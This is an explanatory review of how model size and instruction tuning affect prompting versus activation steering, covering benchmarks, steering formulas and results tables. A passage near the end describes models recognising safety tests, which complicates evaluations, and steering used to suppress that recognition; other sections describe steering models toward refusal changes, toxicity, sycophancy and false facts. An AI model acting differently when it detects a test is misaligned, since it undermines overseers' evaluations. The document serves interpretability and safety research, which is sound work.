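# How model size and instruction tuning change the balance between prompting and activation steering

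## What is being compared, and what it means for the balance to shift

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People usually control such a model by prompting, which means describing what they want in its input text. Activation steering is a newer method that changes the model's activations instead of its input text. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs, and steering usually adds a vector to them. Neither method changes the weights, which are the parameters the model learned in training.

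Changes in models may affect prompting and steering differently. Models keep growing, and developers train nearly all widely used models to follow instructions, which prompting depends on. Researchers disagree about whether steering also benefits from larger models. Most direct comparisons use open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, because steering requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders have only when the developer publishes the weights. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these, so applying any trend from the open models to them is conjecture.

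### Two ways to put a bridge in a recipe

Suppose someone asks a model how to make risotto, and a researcher wants the answer to mention bridges. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built a benchmark from hundreds of concepts of this kind and used the Golden Gate Bridge to illustrate it. An unsteered model would hardly ever mention a bridge in a recipe, so if one appears, the intervention is the likely cause. This also makes the task hard. As Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, the ordinary model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, and a steering method has to work against that.

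With prompting, the researcher puts an instruction such as "work a reference to bridges into every answer" above the question or in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. In AxBench, another language model writes this text. It is told to make sure the concept appears even where it seems out of place, and it may add worked examples, so the prompts being compared with steering are fairly elaborate.

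Steering needs a little more machinery. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, is a stack of layers. For each token it carries a running vector, called the residual stream, from which every layer takes its input and to which every layer adds its output. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, this vector has 1,600 entries. After the last layer the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Steering adds one more term to the sum, a term that no layer computed:

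h' = h + a·v

Here h is the residual stream for one token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, a is the steering strength, and h' is what the following layers receive. If v represents bridges, a positive value of a should make the model write about bridges more, and a negative value should make it write about them less.

The formula leaves three choices open, and much of the disagreement about large models depends on them. One is which layer to steer. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried each layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in a 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in a 13-billion-parameter model.

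Steering works only within a usable window of strengths, where the behaviour changes and the output stays coherent and competent. Too little strength has no effect, while too much ruins the text. Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers after larger ones degraded the quality of the answers. Too much strength can also weaken the target behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that the expression of a trait first rises and then falls as the strength increases. Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues scale v to a length of 1 and set a to a "steering factor" times the largest activation they recorded for the concept, so a factor of 2 there is not equivalent to a multiplier of 2 in the Llama work.

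The last choice is which tokens to steer. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) add their vector at a chosen place in the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the user's prompt, so the steering continues throughout the answer.

Where does v come from? Turner and colleagues took it from a single pair of sentences. They ran "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly" through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. In a test of wedding vectors on GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the completions at the best layer contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering. A single pair is a noisy source, though, and later work mostly averages over many examples. The result is a difference-in-means vector:

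v = (mean of h over answers that mention bridges) − (mean of h over answers that do not)

The hope is that whatever the two sets have in common, such as recipes, politeness or sentence length, cancels out and leaves the direction for bridges. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, is the paired form. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question printed twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers read the activations at that letter, subtract within the pair, and average the differences over all pairs:

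v = (1/N) · Σ [h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter)]

Since the two versions differ by a single token, very little besides the behaviour should survive the subtraction.

A trained steering vector uses the same steering formula, but researchers find v by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps until the steered model gives a high probability to sample answers that mention bridges. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature provides a ready-made steering vector, and the researcher picks the feature whose label fits the target concept.

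Prompting and steering both change a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured the change a prompt makes by taking answers that a model had written under a steering prompt, running them through the model again without that prompt, and calculating the difference in activations. For prompts that asked Llama-3.2-3B for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), the difference at layer 16 was large on some tokens and close to zero on others. The standard steering formula instead adds the same amount at every token, which the researcher has set in advance. This is one reason to expect model size to affect the two methods differently, since a more capable model might get better at working out from a prompt what to change at each token, and steering with a fixed vector doesn't use that ability.

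### What grows with size, and what instruction tuning adds

"Size" usually means the number of parameters, but several other things tend to change with it. Larger models have more layers, so the same layer number marks a different place in the network. Researchers therefore often give the relative depth, which is the steered layer's number divided by the total number of layers. More layers can also mean more computation after the vector is added. The residual stream is usually wider, so a vector from a small model has too few entries for a large one, and researchers have to make a new vector for each size. The typical length of h may also change, which would make the same a a weaker or stronger push. Developers may have trained the larger model on more text. Larger models are also more capable, in that they know more, write better and handle more complicated requests.

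Comparisons across model sizes therefore rarely isolate the effect of size. Wu, Yu and colleagues study models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but the two smaller ones belong to Google's Gemma 2 family and the two larger ones to Gemma 3, so the model generation changes along with the parameter count.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given an instruction about bridges followed by a question about risotto, it may answer the question, but it may equally produce a second question or a forum user's complaint about the first. Instruction tuning trains a base model further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model or chat model. One example is Llama 2 Chat, the model that Panickssery and colleagues steered. It takes the user's question inside special formatting, has learned to adapt its answers to a system prompt, and went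 through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer, in this case partly for safety.

Instruction tuning should help prompting almost by definition. Its effect on steering is less obvious, since it might make some behaviours easier to produce by steering or create tendencies that a steering vector has to counteract. AxBench cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because both of its models, Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, are instruction-tuned. A difference between them may reflect size, better instruction tuning at the larger size, or both.

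### How the steering score works

To compare a prompt with a vector, researchers need one scale for both. The most widely shared is the steering score from AxBench. A judge, itself a language model, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating is for how well the answer works in the concept, the instruction rating for how closely it relates to the user's question, and the fluency rating for how natural the text is. The score is their harmonic mean:

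steering score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Suppose a fluent answer is clearly about risotto but mentions a bridge awkwardly, and is rated 2, 2 and 1. Its score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a flawless recipe that doesn't mention a bridge scores 0, as does a page that just repeats the word "bridge".

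Wu and colleagues include some example outputs in AxBench, all from the 9-billion-parameter model. The question was about natural selection, and the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. The answer under a steering prompt was rated 1 for concept and 2 on each of the other two ratings, for an overall score of 1.5. With a trained steering vector at a factor of 1.0, the answer opened with a meadow at sunset and was only loosely about evolution. It was rated 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2. With the same vector at a factor of 0.2, the answer didn't include the concept at all and scored 0.

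Some features of this score matter for any claim about scale:

- The instruction rating covers topic only. The judge has orders to ignore how informative the answer is, so a steered answer with a wrong recipe can still earn a 2, and the score may miss damage to the model's knowledge or reasoning.
- Fluency and relevance are things that larger models are good at anyway. A steered model can gain on these two ratings without responding any more strongly to the vector.
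- Steering gets a search over strengths. For each concept Wu and colleagues try 14 factors, choose the best on five questions and report the result on five others. A prompt has no such dial, and they score it as it stands.
- The published figure is an average over many concepts. A mean of 1.0 could describe a method that half works every time, or one that is perfect for half the concepts and useless for the rest.

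### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that the balance shifts towards prompting as models grow can mean that prompting improves, that steering weakens, that the absolute gap between the two scores widens, or that the ratio of the steering score to the prompting score falls. Evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The invented scores below show how much these four changes can differ.

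| | Prompting | Steering | Gap | Steering ÷ prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger model | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Both methods have doubled their score. The gap between them has also doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the ratio of steering to prompting has stayed at 0.5. The same data could therefore support a report that prompting is gaining a larger lead or that steering is improving at the same rate. If steering had reached 0.9 in the larger model, the gap would still have widened, to 0.7, but the ratio would have risen to 0.56. If steering had reached only 0.6, the ratio would have fallen to 0.375, even though steering's score had risen by half. The scale also has a maximum of 2, so once prompting comes near it, the gap can close because prompting has little room to improve.

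The studies behind the claim that steering weakens often do not use the steering score. They measure how much a vector changes the model's behaviour from its starting point, which limits the possible change. For example, Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 Chat at 13 billion parameters on questions that test refusal. The unsteered model put an average probability of 0.78 on the refusing answer. Adding the vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. No vector could have added more than 0.22. If a larger model shows a smaller change, the larger model may be harder to steer, or it may simply have started closer to the limit. A shrinking effect also doesn't show whether steering has weakened relative to prompting, since a prompt that asks for the same behaviour has the same limit.

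For someone choosing between prompting and steering today, the gap in performance between them on the model they are using is probably what matters. Whether changing activations remains a usable way to control larger models depends on how well steering itself works. Steering could remain usable even if prompting works much better.

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions from the evidence. The first is that prompting gains an advantage, because a written request changes the behaviour of larger instruction-tuned models more effectively than any vector does. AxBench is usually cited in support. The second is that larger models are harder to steer, so a vector's effect shrinks with model size regardless of how well prompting works. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion from three sizes of Llama 2 chat model in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models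 and refusal mechanisms*. The third is that steering remains competitive when the methods are better. On this view, the poor results come from crude vectors, and trained vectors, or vectors whose strength adjusts from token to token, can largely make up the difference.

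## The case that prompting pulls ahead as models grow

The argument for prompting is that it relies more on the model's abilities than steering does, so it gains more as those abilities improve. A prompt to mention bridges in a risotto recipe relies on the model to find a plausible place for one and keep the recipe usable, which a better model will do better. Developers also try to make each new model follow instructions more closely, and prompting benefits when they succeed. A fixed steering vector doesn't benefit in the same way, because developers don't normally train models to handle a vector added at, say, layer 20.

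The argument's claim that steering doesn't benefit from larger models is doubtful. The layers after the steered one also improve as models grow, and they may make better use of the same steering vector. Researchers also compute a new vector for each model, and a larger model's activations may separate a concept more cleanly from related ones. Steering could therefore improve with size for reasons unrelated to following instructions. Only measurement can settle whether it does, and people usually cite the measurements in AxBench.

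### AxBench at 2 and 9 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model at layers 10 and 20, and the 9-billion-parameter model at layers 20 and 31. For each of these four settings, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with short descriptions. Many of the descriptions concern particular words or symbols, and fewer concern broad ideas.

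Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote to include the concept. The other half are ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The steering methods get their vectors from these examples, while the language model that writes the steering prompt starts from the concept's description. For the test, Wu and colleagues took ten requests per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of requests for evaluating chatbots, and let the Gemma model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each.

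The best steering method in the comparison is one that Wu and colleagues introduced, called ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning). It is a trained steering vector w that does two jobs during training. It first gives a reading of how strongly each token's activations express the concept:

reading = max(0, h · w)

The method then averages the highest readings in the text to get a number r, and adds the vector to every token at that strength:

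h' = h + r·w

In the steering test, the readings no longer set the strength. ReFT-r1 adds w at the strength chosen by the search, as the difference-in-means method does, so it still counts as a fixed vector for this argument.

These are the mean steering scores, out of 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
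| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |

Prompting doesn't involve a layer, but it has two scores per model because Wu and colleagues scored it on two lists of 500 concepts, one for each layer.

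In the smaller model, ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer comes close to prompting. In the larger model it is far behind. Subtracting the scores shows where the change comes from:

| Gap between prompting and | At 2B | At 9B | Increase in gap | Due to prompting | Due to steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, earlier layer | 0.065 | 0.445 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.003 |
| ReFT-r1, later layer | 0.222 | 0.671 | 0.449 | 0.341 | 0.108 |
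| Difference-in-means, earlier layer | 0.401 | 0.753 | 0.352 | 0.377 | −0.025 |
| Difference-in-means, later layer | 0.553 | 0.914 | 0.361 | 0.341 | 0.020 |

In three of the four rows, prompting's improvement accounts for nearly all of the increase in the gap. The exception is ReFT-r1 at the later layer, where a fall in the steering score accounts for about a quarter of the increase. That fall may be due more to the choice of layer 31 than to the size of the model. The ratio of steering to prompting also falls, from 0.91 to 0.59 for ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer and from 0.43 to 0.30 for difference-in-means. So on AxBench, prompting's lead over steering grows by either measure, but there is little sign that steering itself gets worse.

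Prompting's rise evidently doesn't just reflect the fluency and relevance ratings, on which larger models do well anyway. That advantage should have raised the steering scores too, but they stayed where they were. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on the same example answers, scored slightly lower in the larger model. LoReFT, which trains a more flexible edit to the activations than a single vector, gained less than 0.08. These results fit the idea that prompting gains from the larger model's grasp of the request.

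Limited training data may also explain the gap. Every method in the table except prompting depends on fixed training material, and the trained ones learn from only 72 sample answers containing each concept. Those answers may limit the larger model more than the smaller one. If so, better training data or a better training objective would let steering catch up, and the gap would reflect the limits of early 2025 methods.

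Prompting's gain is at least spread across many concepts. Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE features one concept at a time, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting won 90.0% and 91.5% of these comparisons in the smaller model, and 97.6% and 99.1% in the larger. The SAE scores are so low that a method that doesn't beat them on a concept has probably failed on it altogether, and by this measure prompting hardly ever fails at 9 billion parameters. ReFT-r1's win rates fell from 85.2% and 82.3% in the smaller model to 83.6% and 76.0% in the larger.

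### What two sizes can establish

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The rise between 2 and 9 billion parameters could continue, level off soon afterwards, or reflect a threshold, if the 2-billion-parameter model was too weak to handle an elaborate prompt. Wu and colleagues stopped at 9 billion because nobody had published the list of concepts for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2's SAEs, although the SAEs themselves exist. Wu, Yu and colleagues later scored prompting at 12 and 27 billion parameters, but on Gemma 3.

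The concepts also change with model size, since each setting has its own list. This is probably a minor problem, because switching lists within one model moved prompting's score by at most 0.033, while the average rise between the two models was 0.36.

A more serious limitation is that AxBench can't separate the effects of size and instruction tuning. This matters for any claim about size itself, but hardly matters to someone choosing a method, because the larger models people use are nearly always instruction-tuned.

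### A comparison at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The results differ when the gap in model size is much larger. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The user gives Auto Steer a short description such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and works out how active each feature should be. It then returns a small set of edits to the model's activations, which change several features at once.

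Sprejer and colleagues tried to make models show 14 behaviours, including being humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading, while answering 171 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an answer. This setup exposes damage to knowledge and reasoning that the AxBench score may not reflect. GPT-4o-mini rated the behaviour and coherence of each response on scales up to 5. The prompting condition only added a description of the behaviour to the question, and a control condition asked for no behaviour.

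| | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance at both sizes, and for most uses that seems right. Steering is hard to recommend when it lowers a model's accuracy by 13 or 20 points. For some behaviours, the loss was far larger than average. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model to be humorous cut its accuracy to 32.2%, and steering it to be educational cut it to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give.

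As model size increased, however, the results shifted in favour of steering on every measure, the opposite of what we would expect if prompting generally pulled ahead with size. Auto Steer's lead over prompting in behaviour grew from 0.36 to 0.46 points. Its deficit shrank from 19.9 to 13.5 percentage points in accuracy and from 2.38 to 1.05 points in coherence. Compared with the control, steering changed the behaviour by a similar amount in both models (0.56 and 0.48 points), but the 70-billion-parameter model lost less than half as much coherence as the smaller one.

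Prompting had an oddly small effect in the larger model, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02 points over the control. Some of the 14 behaviours had little room to rise, since an answer to an exam question is already professional (4.9 out of 5 in both models) and fairly analytical. But humour and empathy started near the bottom, so a prompt that worked well on those would have raised the average. The larger model seems to have mostly kept answering the exam question in its usual manner. That would also help to explain why prompting did no damage, since an instruction that barely changes an answer is unlikely to spoil it. The prompts in AxBench were much more insistent, and a test of Auto Steer against prompts like those might have come out differently.

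This comparison doesn't isolate size either. The 8-billion-parameter model is from Llama 3.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model is from Llama 3.3, a later release, so post-training may account for some of the difference. Auto Steer also didn't search over steering strengths as AxBench did, so it may have steered the 8-billion-parameter model too hard. If so, a gentler setting would have done less damage to that model and made the apparent benefit of size smaller. I would not infer a scaling law from these figures, but they do count against the idea that a larger model always widens prompting's lead.

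### Broad targets and specific ones

The size of prompting's lead also depends on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests related targets at three levels of detail. In the personality domain, for example, the broadest target is to express autonomy. The next level specifies how, by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice. The most specific level requires the answer to contain the word "self-authored". The sentiment and language feature domains have the same three levels, with eight concepts at each.

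The scoring resembles that of AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. Xu and colleagues compared prompting with difference-in-means vectors and with RePS, the trained steering vector that Wu, Yu and colleagues had proposed. The personality scores for Gemma 2 at 9 billion parameters show the pattern clearly:

| Level of detail | No steering | Prompting | Difference-in-means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
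| What to express | 0.58 | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| How to express it | 1.01 | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Which words to use | 0.06 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

For the two broader levels, steering matches or slightly outperforms prompting. When the target is a particular word, the difference-in-means vector has no effect. Increasing the strength evidently didn't help, because for seven of the eight concepts at that level the search chose the lowest strength it chose anywhere. RePS keeps some control but does much worse than prompting.

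Results for the other domains and models are mostly similar. Xu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, which makes nine combinations of model and domain. The best steering method beats a plain prompt in seven of the nine at the broadest level, but the plain prompt wins all nine at the most specific level. Picking the best steering method after seeing the results favors steering a little, and so does using a plain prompt. With three worked examples added to the prompt, prompting wins six of the nine at the broadest level and ties one. Including three examples seems fair, since the steering methods learn from 70 training examples per concept.

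Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar limit with a more flexible method, which steers along one direction with a strength that varies from token to token. This method compares well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting stays ahead on IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions about the form of an answer, where the requests are too complex for a single direction to represent.

SteerEval can't show a trend with size, because its three models all have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and come from different families, but it does offer a possible reason for the large gap on AxBench. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompting does so well there partly because steering struggles with narrow targets, and many AxBench concepts are narrow. This would explain a large gap at any one size, but it would explain why the gap grows only if larger models also improve more at specific requests than at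 broad ones. That is plausible but needs a test at several sizes.

### Does prompting itself always improve with size?

The case for prompting depends on larger models responding better to prompts. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tested this without activation steering in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. For each of 32 traits, such as agreeableness, risk-seeking and political conservatism, they put statements expressing the trait or its opposite into the system prompt, under the line "You abide by the following principles". They then asked the model, yes or no, whether it would say other statements about the same trait.

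Their measure is the share of the full possible range that the prompt moves the model:

steerability = [d(before, limit) − d(after, limit)] / d(one limit, the other)

Here "before" and "after" are the model's answers without and with the prompt, and a "limit" is what the answers would be if they all expressed the trait or all expressed its opposite. The Wasserstein distance, d, measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. For yes-or-no answers, steerability is roughly the change in the share of answers that express the trait. If a model gives agreeable answers 70% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it, its steerability towards agreeableness is about 0.2.

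Miehling and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to steer by prompting, and most of their results support this. With a single statement in the prompt, average steerability towards a trait rises from 0.05 in IBM's 7-billion-parameter Granite model to 0.12 in the 13-billion-parameter version, and from 0.10 in Microsoft's Phi-3 mini to 0.23 in the larger Phi-3 medium. More advanced models also tend to move further and level off after fewer statements. Miehling and colleagues think such models can infer what the user wants from less text.

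The exception is Granite's response to prompts for the opposite of a trait. These prompts produced an average shift of 0.16 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger, and for political views the shift fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Lack of room to fall doesn't explain this, because the larger model started slightly higher on average across the 32 traits (0.72 against 0.68).

But the models' different starting points may explain part of the Phi-3 result. Phi-3 mini gives extraverted answers 92% of the time before any prompt, so it has little room to increase, while Phi-3 medium starts at about 50%. The measure divides by the whole range rather than by the room that remains, so the larger model could score higher towards extraversion without being any more responsive. The Granite models are stronger evidence for an effect of size in this direction, because the larger one moved further towards the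 traits despite starting closer to the limit. But the two Granite models also differ in instruction tuning, as their names (7b-lab and 13b-chat-v2) suggest.

These results differ more between model families than with model size. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.22 and 0.24, about level with Phi-3 medium and roughly twice as high as the 13-billion-parameter Granite. How well a model responds to a prompt seems to depend at least as much on its training as on its size.

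## The case that larger models are harder to steer from inside

AxBench found roughly that prompting improved between 2 and 9 billion parameters while steering stayed about as effective. A stronger claim is that steering itself becomes less effective as models grow. If so, a vector that changes a small model's behaviour will have less effect on a large one, and in a large enough model no steering strength will change behaviour without ruining the output.

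Researchers have proposed two main reasons why larger models might be harder to steer. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector. Every later layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so a model with more layers after the steered one may dilute the vector more. The other proposed reason is redundant recall, meaning that a larger model may retrieve a fact at several layers. If a vector then adds the wrong answer at one layer, later layers may restore the right one.

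These explanations lead to different predictions. Drowning out should weaken every kind of steering, and the effect should grow with the number of layers after the vector. Redundant recall should mainly protect facts the model knows well from steering, and there is no obvious reason for it to protect tone or choice of topic.

### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali and colleagues tested CAA on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their questions were dangerous requests with two possible answers. In one example a user asks for help with stealing money, and the model can choose between declining and offering tips. For each layer they computed a refusal vector, added it at every token position, and recorded how far the model's rate of refusing answers moved. They did this one layer at a time and took the largest change as the model's peak effect. The peak effect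 fell as the models got larger, and they fitted a curve to it:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·exp(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect, so a y of 0.21 is a change of 21 percentage points. The formula gives these values:

| Llama 2 Chat | Layers in the model | Peak effect from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32 | 0.21 |
| 13B | 40 | 0.09 |
| 70B | 80 | 0.08 |

The fit can't show that the pattern holds at other model sizes, although the paper's title suggests this by calling it a scaling law. The formula has three adjustable numbers and there are three data points. A curve of this kind can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall and then level off, so a good fit was nearly guaranteed and isn't evidence that the true relationship is exponential. Below about 2.3 billion parameters, the formula gives a change of more than 100 percentage points, which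 is impossible. It is also a poor basis for expecting steering to fail in very large models, because it is practically flat above 13 billion parameters. Taken literally, it predicts that a 700-billion-parameter model would respond to steering as well as the 70-billion-parameter one.

More than nine tenths of the fall in the steering effect comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which doesn't fit well with the idea that later layers drown out the vector. The best layer was about 40% of the way through the network, leaving roughly 19 layers after the vector in the smallest model, 24 in the middle one and 48 in the largest. The effect dropped by more than half with the first five extra layers, then hardly changed with the next 24. If later layers were drowning out the vector, we would expect most of the loss in the second step.

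The first step, from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, may reflect a ceiling effect. A chat model already refuses most dangerous requests, so if the 13-billion-parameter model started closer to 100% refusal than the 7-billion-parameter one, it had less room to move. In the test by Panickssery and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter model already leaned strongly towards refusal before any steering. This ceiling doesn't limit the effect of subtracting the vector, and Ali and colleagues did see larger effects in that direction at all three sizes. But results for one behaviour at one strength can't support a general claim about size. Ali and colleagues leave other behaviours, larger strengths and steering at several layers to later work.

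Ali has since co-authored some of that later work. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) applied CAA to the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct. They steered towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking, and varied the strength from −10 to 10. On multiple-choice questions like those used to produce the vectors, positive strengths up to about 2 made the smaller model choose more of the matching answers, and higher strengths made it choose fewer. In the larger model, the improvement lasted up to a strength of about 6. The peak was equally high in both models, and Hao and colleagues describe the larger model's curve as the smaller model's stretched sideways.

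If Llama 2 behaves in the same way, a test at one fixed strength would make the large model seem hard to steer even though a higher strength would produce the full effect. Nobody has repeated the refusal test on Llama 2 with a range of strengths, so this explanation of the earlier result remains a guess. Still, the possibility means that the fit can't be used as evidence that large models are harder to steer in general.

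### A false fact and a narrowing window

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that the range of usable steering strengths could disappear as models become more capable. If more capable models recover from stronger pushes, the minimum effective strength rises. If the maximum strength they tolerate without too much damage doesn't also rise, the two eventually meet, and every strength is then either too weak or too damaging.

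The author had Claude, Anthropic's model, run a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models. Claude tried to steer each model into answering the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" incorrectly (the correct answer is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in two versions of a sentence, one ending by calling the caracara an owl and the other a hawk. At each strength, Claude recorded how many of the model's replies contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model failed. The usable window was the range of strengths at which the replies contained "owl" and the model could still program.

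The smaller models had such a window. The larger ones became incoherent before they began to give the wrong answer, so this method couldn't steer them. The author then tried two more questions on only the three smallest models, one with a vector from Canberra to Sydney and the other with a vector from Mercury to Venus. The window again narrowed as the models got larger, although the planet question was the easiest of the three to steer.

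The author deliberately chose a false fact because some researchers use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is in a safety test, which amounts to making it believe something untrue. The author suspects that steering against a firmly known fact may harm a model more than steering against a vague suspicion of being in a test. In the comments, the author says steering most likely worked so badly overall because false facts are especially difficult, perhaps together with a lack of skill at steering. The author still finds the difference between the smaller and larger models worrying.

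But redundant recall would also produce that difference, and the author favours this explanation. A larger Gemma model probably knows more about caracaras and retrieves the answer in more places. If so, the experiment shows that well-known facts are hard to dislodge, and this may not apply to a vector for bridges or a cheerful tone. An experiment could separate the two possibilities by choosing facts for each model so that all the models know theirs equally well, or by steering towards something that is neither true nor false.

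The experiment is also very small. Each vector comes from a single pair of words, which is the noisiest way to make one. The first vector runs from hawk to owl and doesn't push directly against "falcon", the answer it has to displace. This can't fully explain why the window narrowed, because it also narrowed for the other two vectors, which did push against the correct answer. With five coding problems, one extra failure moves the score by 20 percentage points, so the upper edge of each window is approximate. The author says the post was meant to point out signs of a problem, not to solve it.

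Several commenters objected that the author had tried only the simplest form of steering. One suggested that larger models may arrange their concepts in more complicated shapes, so that pushing activations in a straight line moves them into regions the model never uses. Better vectors might then solve the problem. The author accepts this, but answers that anyone relying on steering for safety would have to keep finding better methods as models improve, which is worse than having a method that simply works. Another commenter recommended steering more layers and testing more varied questions, and reported that their own method, which steers through the model's weights, had reached no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Others thought that the larger models might be correcting for the steering, or that Google's safety training had made its open models resistant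 to it.

The post bases "soon" on an analogy with test recognition. Models first showed signs of recognising tests in early 2024, and about 18 months later they did so often enough to complicate safety evaluations. The post suggests that resistance to steering might grow as quickly, but no measurement of steering supports that rate.

Evidence from other models mostly suggests the opposite about the upper edge of the window. In the comparison by Sprejer and colleagues, the larger Llama model lost less coherence than the smaller one. Hao and colleagues also found that coherence fell more slowly in their larger model as they raised the steering strength, in a test on open-ended questions unlike those used to make the vectors. Their vectors hardly changed either model's behaviour on those questions, so the result is stronger evidence that the larger model stays coherent under steering than that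 steering works on it.

Their results on MMLU, a test of knowledge, don't fit the pattern. At a strength of 2, with vectors made from 89 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.7% higher with steering than without it, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 8.4% lower. Under steering, a larger model may write more coherently than a smaller one without being better at recalling facts. If so, whether the window narrows depends partly on which kind of damage a researcher measures.

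### Tests with more concepts and more sizes

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the claim in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They wanted examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, so they steered OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They compared the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on answers of up to 256 tokens, using four ways of making the steering vector and ten steering strengths.

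Deshpande and colleagues scored the answers on how well they showed the target concept, how coherent they were and how varied their vocabulary was, then took the harmonic mean of the three scores. The smaller model did significantly better in eight of the 16 combinations of concept and method, the larger model did significantly better in two, and the other six showed no clear difference. The smaller model also scored higher on average when they counted only how well the answers showed the concept, so the unusual scoring doesn't fully explain the result.

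This test is much broader than the refusal questions or the caracara. It also counts against drowning out as the only cause of a decline, because Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer, so the larger model had no long run of untouched layers in which to dilute the vector. Redundant recall doesn't seem a natural explanation for a difference in toxicity or sycophancy either.

Like earlier comparisons, this one is weakened by averaging over the same ten strengths for both models. If the larger model responds best at other strengths, as Llama 3 did, the average will understate how well it can be steered. All four concepts are also faults that developers try to train out of their models, so the result may not extend to harmless targets. Deshpande and colleagues limit the finding to OLMo because they had only two models from one family, and they describe the earlier evidence on size as contradictory.

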